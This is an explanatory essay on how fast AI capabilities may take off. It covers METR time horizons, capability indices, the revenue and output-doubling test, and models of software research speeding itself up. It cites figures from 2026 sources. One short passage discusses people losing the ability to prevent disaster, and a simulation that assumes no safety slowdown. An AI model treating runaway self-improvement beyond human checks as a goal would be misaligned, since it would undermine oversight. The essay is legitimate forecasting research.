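The last row comes from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026 she forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, half her median, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that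 set unreliable. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of the measurements that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, near the top of the range Cotra gave in January.

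However, the same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AIs. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

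This could explain part of the apparent acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so models crossed the easy stretch just when the trend seemed to steepen. But the easy stretch cannot explain the rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, because all of that growth took place beyond it. The horizon doubled every 113 days over those nine months, still much faster than the long-run rate.

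### A capabilities index and two ARC tests

According to Epoch AI, a single benchmark lasts only one to three years before the best models approach full marks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch, to place models from different years on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The statistics come from exam design. For a similar index of mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a model's chance of answering a question correctly as

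$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply success depends on ability. A model far below the difficulty of a test scores close to zero, and one far above it scores close to 100%. Steady growth in $\theta$ therefore produces a flat line on any one test, then a steep climb, then another flat line.

Some of the fastest gains have been on the ARC-AGI tests, which present puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2 the solver infers a rule from a few examples, and in ARC-AGI-3 it must learn how an unfamiliar, game-like environment works by acting in it. Chollet and colleagues' May 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2 reported a score of 3% for o3. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1%.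 Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter reported the newest results in November 2026.

| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months looks like a jump. If the ability behind the score had grown by the same amount every month, starting from a score of exactly 1%, the formula would give the following hypothetical scores.

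| 2026 | March | May | July | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if ability rises steadily | 1% | 4% | 16% | 46% | 79% |

The actual scores in between may have followed another path, so the example shows only that the two endpoints do not require a sudden change in ability. Over the same eight months, Epoch AI's trend line for the general index rises by about nine points, as it does over any other eight months since late 2024. As with the emergent abilities of earlier models, such a climb in a test score can still be dangerous if the test measures a dangerous ability. The adapted setup shows another problem with single tests, because it raised one model's score by 30 percentage points without changing the model's abilities.

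### Trend, bend or jump

The record since 2019 can be described as an unbroken exponential trend, a trend that bent in 2024, or a discontinuity. METR's data partly support the unbroken trend. The doubling time since 2019 was the same with the new tasks as with the old ones, though an exponential trend fitted slightly less well. But Cotra calculated that this trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. If the figure of a working week is about right, that forecast was too low by at least a factor of two.

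Epoch AI tested for a change of slope by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data from each of four measures and comparing how well they predicted the next six months. For the general index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. For the fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, one straight line fitted best. Other accelerating curves did almost as well on the first three measures, so the data are consistent with either a single bend or a trend that keeps steepening.

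Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the general index rises by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The fitted lines allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain was a jump.

| Fitted score on the index | September 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older models (extended beyond February 2025) | 132.6 | 143.7 |
| Reasoning models | 137.3 | 162.0 |
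| Difference | 4.7 | 18.2 |

The first reasoning models were 4.7 points above the old trend line, which equals about nine months of progress at the old rate or four months at the new one. For comparison, Christiano put AlphaGo Zero about ten years ahead of its trend. By June 2026, a series of small improvements had brought reasoning models to a level that the old line would not reach until 2029. The initial jump accounts for only a quarter of their lead over the old line at that point, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

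This makes a bend with a small jump the best of the three descriptions, though its cause is less certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the change in METR's horizons to October. Epoch AI notes that companies started using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer over the same few months, so the models labeled as reasoning models may be only part of the change.

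The scale is also open to question. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper part of the scale would sharpen the bend, and compressing it would remove the bend. METR's unit of human time is easier to interpret, but Fithian's result shows that its steps aren't equal either. The claim that progress roughly doubled in speed is therefore about particular tests, and most of its support comes from the speedup appearing on several of them.

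Christiano can point out that the new method gave OpenAI no lasting lead. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model in January 2025 that scored four points higher on the index than o1-preview had four months earlier, and Google and Anthropic released theirs by the end of February. Greatly increasing reinforcement learning did not produce a leap either. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that this would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but he found progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

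Yudkowsky's side can point out that anyone who extended the trend of early 2024 would have been badly wrong two years later. The same happens in Kosoy's hypothetical example, where a new method speeds up growth without a jump. The acceleration in 2024 was milder, and so far the index has risen linearly at a faster rate rather than exploding. But it shows that progress in a crowded field can change speed within a few months, and that progress can be unpredictable even when it is continuous.

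Progress may have sped up again. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that abilities have recently been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It is again unclear how much of this is a jump rather than a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader who refitted the published scores, found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also matched them well.

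### Beyond tasks a computer can check

Most of the evidence for the faster trend comes from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily apply reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how far the gains extend to other work. If they don't extend far, the faster trend reflects progress on the kinds of tasks companies train models to do more than progress in AI generally.

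Horizons vary greatly between kinds of task. METR (2026) found them about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. In the November update, METR also tested judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. The best designs were still much closer to an acceptable standard than those of a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

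Results from ordinary workplaces support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch AI index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, he found that the METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

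The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index, so they are not METR's own measurements. His critics have also pointed out that impossible tasks can badly distort an 80% horizon. Under METR's formula with $\beta$ equal to 1, the 80% horizon would fall to a quarter of its true value if 15% of tasks were impossible at every length, and to a twentieth if 19% were. A modest number of impossible requests could therefore explain much of the difference in level, though not obviously the slower growth.

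The Olympiad is the best evidence on the other side. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which no program could mark, and OpenAI's researchers said they had developed general techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. This was the main thing that interested Epoch AI about the result, because many fields have work that experts can judge but computers cannot. However, mathematicians agree unusually well about what counts as a valid proof, and there is no comparable agreement about how to choose a research direction.

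Together, the results suggest that the training generalises, but with a delay and a loss of reliability. Either could greatly affect takeoff. AI research includes programming, which computers can check, and decisions about what to try next, whose value may take months to become clear. If models improve slowly at those decisions, people will have to keep directing the research, and the sharp acceleration that Nesov and Forethought expect once AIs work alone will come later. If models are only a year or two behind in judgement, the acceleration will be delayed by about that long.

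## Whether AI transforms the economy before takeoff

Christiano originally predicted that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one. Benchmarks don't measure output, only what AIs can do. Models could improve smoothly on every test while output stayed on trend until just before it doubled in a year, and by his definition that would be a fast takeoff.

### Revenue as early evidence

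On both the slow and fast views, AI has a large effect on world output only shortly before growth becomes explosive, so in 2023 Christiano proposed AI revenue as an earlier sign. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins. On the fast view they earn less, but its supporters had not said how much less, so Christiano spread the fast view's prediction evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from $10 million a year (about what a team of ten might earn) to $10 trillion.

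That range covers six factors of ten. If revenue reaches $R$ and takeoff still hasn't happened, the share of the fast view's predictions that have already failed is

$$f = \frac{\log_{10}(R/\$10\text{ million})}{6}$$

People who hold the slow view expected revenue to get that far, so the odds in favour of that view rise by a factor of $1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of the range that revenue has passed. That fraction is a third at $1 billion, which gives a factor of 3/2, and two thirds at $100 billion, which gives a factor of 3.

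Christiano guessed that large general systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion within two or three years. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of more than $20 billion a year, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. OpenAI's revenue alone gives a factor of about 2.2, and adding its competitors' revenue raises the factor. The table shows how the factor depends on the range.

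| Range for the fast view | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion (Christiano's) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |

Disputes about what counts as AI revenue matter little because the scale is logarithmic. On Christiano's range, $50 billion in revenue gives a factor of 2.6 and $200 billion gives 3.5. He thought companies' costs might be a better measure than revenue, which changes when a transaction moves inside a firm.

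Evidence that is three times as likely under a slow takeoff as under a fast one would move someone from 90% confidence in a fast takeoff to 75%, but someone at 99% would only drop to 97%. Until takeoff happens, this kind of evidence can only count against the fast view. Christiano compared the dispute to one between a person who expects the world to end at a fixed time and another who expects it to end at a random moment before then. Each hour that passes without the world ending is evidence against the second person's view.

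One commenter replied that this amounted to saying Yudkowsky thought general AI might have arrived by now and it hadn't, so the same evidence would also favour people who think general AI is impossible. Christiano accepted the paraphrase if "by now" meant the point at which AI earns $1 billion a year, not the year 2023.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, objected that Christiano had made up a prediction for him. Byrnes thought his belief in a fast takeoff had as little to do with the revenue of language models as the law of conservation of energy has to do with the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be absurd, he argued, to say that the law implicitly spreads its prediction for the half-life from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to count the measured value against the law.

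Christiano answered that any claim about takeoff speed does limit the revenue from language models. If they transform the world first, takeoff is slow, whatever Byrnes's AI does later. Byrnes must therefore expect their impact to level off, and Christiano asked at what revenue. Most of the argument would not apply to a plateau between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but he saw no principled reason why language models could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

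Byrnes suggested that language models might end up about as important as the internet. He also thought nobody could reasonably have expected AI to stop below $1 billion, since the translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. The controversial part of the slow view was that AI would later grow to $100 trillion, and reaching the first billion was not evidence either way.

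The range in the last row of the table starts at $1 billion to account for Byrnes's point. Revenue of $100 billion would still double the odds of a slow takeoff. Christiano denied that the early success had been obvious. He didn't think anyone could have been sure in advance that imitating human text would produce systems able to handle customer support or help programmers. His own probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world had risen from 25% to 50%.

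Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing weak thinking, which can automate a lot of work, from strong thinking, which leads to general intelligence. On that view, the important question is whether a model's output shows strong thinking, and nobody can tell that from its revenue. The commenter accepted that the evidence favoured Christiano, but only by about two bits (a factor of four in the odds), too little to change a confident person's mind. Christiano replied that ten factors of two take someone from 99.9% confidence to 50%, so nobody can keep ignoring a couple of them every few years.

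Byrnes is right that Christiano invented the evenly spread prediction, and some people who expect a fast takeoff predict high revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading companies would earn a great deal before superintelligence, and in 2026 their revenue was about 80% of what it had forecast. High revenue is therefore strong evidence against a takeoff that begins in a small project, but weak evidence against one that begins in a huge industry.

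### How fast the AI sector can grow

AI can earn hundreds of billions of dollars without noticeably affecting world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. In 2025 one commenter on the takeoff dispute saw no effect of AI on world output, let alone a doubling. But a sector that earned $100 billion and tripled every year would add less than two percentage points to annual growth in each of its first three years, then about 5, 15 and 39 points in the next three. So the absence of a boom so far is consistent with either a slow or a fast takeoff.

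In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano worked out how fast AI would have to grow to fail his test. He assumed AIs could replace people in every job, so that world output was AI output plus human output. If AI output triples each year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from matching human output to three times that amount. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubles world output, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The table extends the calculation to other growth rates, holding human output constant.

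| AI output multiplies each year by | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, as a share of human output | 200% | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Growth in world output over the previous four years | 185% | 98% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Takeoff | Slow | Borderline | Fast | Fast |

When Christiano wrote, he thought the output of general AI was growing more than threefold a year, which would mean a fast takeoff if it continued. He expected several things to slow it down. Companies can't keep increasing their investment at the same rate once they are spending hundreds of billions. AI research also needs computers and large training runs, so doubling the number of researchers would not double progress.

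He put more weight on complementarity, meaning that people and AIs produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. For instance, an AI that can do only short tasks is worth more to a company whose employees plan the long ones, and it raises output years before it can replace anybody completely. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this difference in task length would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. A commenter thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said they would expect a slow takeoff if they changed their mind about this.

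AI companies could also make takeoff faster by using their AIs mainly for AI research, a field in which only a small minority of people work. If companies put half of their AIs' labour into it, progress would speed up noticeably once the AIs could do the work of millions of people, rather than billions. Their share of the world's work would still be tiny at that point.

In that case the result of the test could depend on how economists value research. If they price an AI's research like other skilled work, output may rise early enough for takeoff to count as slow, but if they count only what the AI sells to the rest of the economy, the same events may count as fast. Christiano thought some measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and other plausible measures a slow one. He thought the most important question was how much general AI would earn before it became transformative.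 If it earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the answer would depend heavily on how investors valued AI companies.

### Short timelines and the doubling test

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a comment on Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 exchange that slow takeoff conflicted with short timelines. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, he wrote, Christiano's view implied that the world economy should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. Economic growth should then probably have been accelerating when he wrote the comment, but it wasn't.

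This could mean either that powerful AI was further away or that takeoff would be fast. Kokotajlo said that Cotra and Christiano mostly drew the first conclusion, while he mostly drew the second. He also recalled Christiano saying that general AI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

The conflict sharpened as people's timelines shortened. By 2025 commenters pointed out that anyone who expected superintelligence within a few years was forecasting what Christiano would call a fast takeoff, since output had not begun its four-year doubling. One was willing to bet at two to one against that doubling coming first, because AI was scaling much faster than it was producing economic value.

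*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. Suppose world output grows 3% a year until the end of 2026. The table shows how fast it would then have to grow to double over the four years before the first one-year doubling.

| First one-year doubling begins at the start of | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
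|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth needed each year from 2027 until then | 83% | 37% | 25% | 19% |

Kokotajlo's date is for the automation of AI research, not for explosive growth. If explosive growth followed soon after, a slow takeoff would require world output to start growing almost immediately at a rate far beyond anything in modern history. But if building the factories, robots and power plants took another five years, output could still double gradually first. Someone can consistently expect both powerful AI by 2028 and a slow takeoff if they also expect a long delay between powerful AI and explosive growth.

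Christiano's estimates have moved towards a fast takeoff. In 2021 he put the chance of one at about 30%, and gave 10–20% to the "crazier" world he thought Yudkowsky imagined. In his later reply about the tripling model, he raised the 30% to 40–50%. In the spring of 2026 a LessWrong commenter, who said they had spoken to him a few days earlier, reported that he now thought a slow takeoff was only 40% likely. The commenter did not give Christiano's reasons.

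When he raised his estimate to 40–50%, he had become less confident that the economy would change early enough, but he was not coming round to Yudkowsky's view. He said that almost all of the probability was on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. His probability for a much more abrupt jump, with AI leaping ahead without warning, had continued to fall and was below 10%.

### Smooth technology and an abrupt economy

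One commenter gave an example of how AI can progress smoothly and still transform the economy suddenly. Suppose scaling works all the way to superintelligence, which takes 10³⁴ operations to train, and the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³, about a third as many. If training budgets grow a little more than threefold a year, the two systems arrive only a year apart. Developers could train any number of models in between and find no jump in ability.

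A year gives the weaker AI little time to spread through the economy. The same commenter expected that if timelines were short and AI could greatly accelerate its own software research, world growth would probably not reach even 25% a year before AI was far more capable than people. Technical progress would be continuous, but economic growth would stay normal until near the end, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

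Output may also be the wrong measure. Kokotajlo argued in his comment that people would probably lose the ability to prevent a disaster before world economic growth accelerated. He thought it more useful to ask whether smaller failures would give warning, and whether AI tools would be good enough to help with alignment. Passing the doubling test would not guarantee such warnings or tools, and a world that failed it might still have both if companies used capable AIs in safety research years before most businesses used them at all.

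Larsen wanted to replace the test with a list of milestones and the expected time between them, such as the automation of coding, all AI research and nearly the whole economy. Milestones would separate progress inside AI companies from its effects outside them. A critic replied that forecasting dates could distract from the underlying disagreement about whether progress is smooth or sharp. The answer heavily affects the time between the first two milestones, but the time between the last two also depends on how quickly people can build machines and change how they work.

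## Whether software research can speed itself up

Once AI can do all of a leading company's research, how fast AI improves after that depends largely on whether the research speeds itself up. The company runs many copies of the AI on its chips to look for better algorithms. Better algorithms let the company run more copies, or more capable ones, without buying more chips, and those copies look for further improvements.

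Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought gives an example. One AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in 1.5 months. If the work per doubling keeps rising by half, each doubling takes less time than the last, and all of them together take eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, those doublings take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

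AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips or helping to build more of them. Historically, chip research has had the better returns. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for GPUs between 2006 and 2022. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because factories also became cheaper through practice and scale. But manufacturing and construction usually delay the use of a better chip design by years, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately. The software loop could therefore produce the most sudden takeoff.

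### The growth model

Most work on the question uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency $A$. On the right, $L$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress at a given moment, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

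While people do the research, $L$ depends on hiring. After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, $L$ is proportional to $A$, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or in other words if

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

This has the same structure as Yudkowsky's reactor, with $r$ in place of the neutron multiplication factor. Each doubling of software takes $2^{\beta(1-r)}$ times as long as the one before. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last when $r$ is 1.2, and about 7% more when $r$ is 0.8. The table shows the total time in months if the first doubling takes one month.

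| Improvement in software | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 13.9 | 10 | 7.5 |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 41.8 | 20 | 11.2 |
| About a billionfold (30 doublings) | 97.5 | 30 | 13.1 |
| Endless doublings | never | never | 14.9 |

Real software would reach physical limits long before the last row. In the earlier rows, the first thousandfold improvement takes about a year or less in two of the columns and 14 months in the other, so someone watching the first few doublings would have trouble telling whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

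Forethought defines $r$ as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To see why this is the same quantity, rewrite the equation as

$$\frac{d(A^{\beta})}{dt} = \beta k L^{\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, $A^{\beta}$ grows in proportion to all the research done so far. Doubling that research doubles $A^{\beta}$, so $A$ doubles $1/\beta$ times. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the two definitions still agree as long as effort has been growing exponentially for some time.

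But how quickly progress accelerates depends on $\lambda$ as well as $r$. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work in their examples, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 1. At an $r$ of 1.2, each doubling would then take 11% less time than the one before, rather than 7% less.

### Estimates from chess engines and computer vision

Nobody can yet observe fully automated research, so estimates of $r$ are based on research done by people. The quickest method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For the chess program Stockfish, efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew 23% a year, which gives an $r$ of 2.4.

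That shortcut works only if both quantities have grown steadily for a long time. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, they found an $r$ of only 0.83. Their version allows for sudden improvements, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began using a neural network to judge positions. The fitted $\beta$ was 0.48, close to the value in the example above.

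For each of four other fields, they had only an average rate of software progress over several years. They started with a range of possible values for $r$ from 0.03 to 37.5, then narrowed it using that average and the growth in the number of people publishing in the field.

| Field | Rate of software progress | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
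| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT), 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the estimate for SAT solvers has a range entirely above 1, and it relies on a rough inference about their rate of progress. The source for that rate found that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that software had kept pace with Moore's law. The computer vision estimate describes the computing power needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning estimate describes the data needed. The feedback loop depends on the computing power needed to run an AI, which may not fall at the same rate.

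For these reasons, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, gives most weight to chess. It concludes that an $r$ above 1 is very plausible for software but that the data are not strong evidence for a software-only runaway. One reason for caution is that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, so better hardware may have made much of the software progress possible.

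Even showing that research effort drives progress is hard. Erdil and colleagues estimated an $r$ of about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole, but they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They found statistically significant evidence of an effect for Stockfish, but warned that the causation might run both ways, since developers may do more testing when a project looks promising.

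Eth and Davidson started from the computer vision estimate. They thought $r$ might be up to twice as high because better software makes AIs more capable as well as cheaper, and up to twice as high again because developers also improve models after pretraining. That gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would no longer be growing. They put the chance of a software-only acceleration at 30% to 60%, assuming people do not prevent it.

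### The rate of software progress

All these estimates depend on how fast software is improving. If it is improving twice as fast as researchers think, with the same effort, $r$ is twice as high.

Ho and Besiroglu estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the gain at about sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 months. They measured ability on a single scale built from many benchmarks, much like Epoch AI's index, and describe their result as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Eth and Davidson had settled on a doubling every six months, between the eight-month figure for training and an informal estimate that the cost of running a language model of fixed ability halves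 every 3.6 months. The informal estimate also includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

A calculation by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI shows how much the choice matters. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimated $r$ from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, and they gave compute two thirds of the weight. They took software efficiency to be growing threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, this gives

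$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Using a sixfold gain instead of a threefold one raises $r$ to about 1.6, so the same company falls on either side of the threshold depending on which published rate one uses. Neither estimate accounts for the compute that experiments need, and doing so would cut $r$ to a third in Ho and Whitfill's baseline.

Chan and colleagues also repeated the older method of counting papers, this time including language models. Their central estimates of $r$ were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held back research, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

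### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Even if $r$ starts above 1, the acceleration could be slow or end early. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate its speed and size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that its stock of chips then stays fixed and that nobody slows the work to check its safety.

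Davidson and Houlden's simulation repeatedly doubles the level of software. Each doubling takes $2^{p(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the last, where $p$ is $\lambda$ reduced to reflect the share of software progress that comes from researchers' work rather than experiments. The simulation also lowers $r$ by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that $r$ reaches zero when software can improve no further. They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges.

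| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The company has 900 times as much research labour as before, but the median speed-up is only eightfold, because the AIs duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. A simple version of the growth model gave a 15-fold speed-up. Five AI researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite had guessed that overall AI progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value than most of their methods suggested, partly because weaker AIs would already have found the easiest improvements.

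They reached their central value for $r$ through a series of adjustments to the computer vision estimate.

| Consideration | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AIs | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
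| Software moves closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments almost triple the estimate, and the downward ones then cut it to less than a third. An $r$ of 1.2 therefore depends mostly on judgement about how these adjustments balance, and only loosely on measurement.

How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first such AI takes about 10²⁸ operations, compared with roughly 10²⁴ for everything a human brain does in 30 years of learning. That suggests room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people, though they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold. They estimate that AI could then become 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times as efficient as people, for instance by learning from better teaching material and without the brain's physical constraints. Effective compute,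 which combines hardware and software gains, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each tenfold improvement as one year of progress.

They give a probability of about 60% that software progress alone would "compress >3 years of AI progress into <1 year", and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into one. "AI progress" means progress at recent rates from both compute and software. They assume that each has contributed half, so matching three years of AI progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

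They also give a probability of about 60% that progress will keep accelerating after the initial speed-up, which is the share of their range for $r$ that lies above 1. This is easy to confuse with the main result, but progress does not have to keep accelerating for three years of it to happen in one.

With every parameter set to its median, the paper's equations give about 26 doublings of software in the first year, compared with four a year recently. That is six and a half years of software progress, or slightly more than three years of total progress. But the pace rises by only about 16% over the first eight doublings, then falls as $r$ drops below 1. If software had kept improving at eight times its old rate, it would have doubled 32 times. In the median case, most of the speedup comes from replacing the researchers, and the feedback adds little. To get ten years of progress in one, the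 company would probably need $r$ to stay high for much longer and the limits to be far away.

Davidson and Houlden also tested whether the time needed to train new models would slow progress. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In one version of the simulation, the company uses part of its efficiency gains to shorten training, halving its length each time the pace of progress doubles. This hardly changes the results. In another version, AI helps increasingly with research over the five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises from 17% to 32%, presumably because this version starts with a higher $r$ and more room for improvement.

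These results fall between the positions that formed after 2022. Davidson and Houlden give only about a 20% chance of an acceleration faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, while Erdil and Barnett doubted that an acceleration would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little trust in the exact numbers.

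### What human research can show

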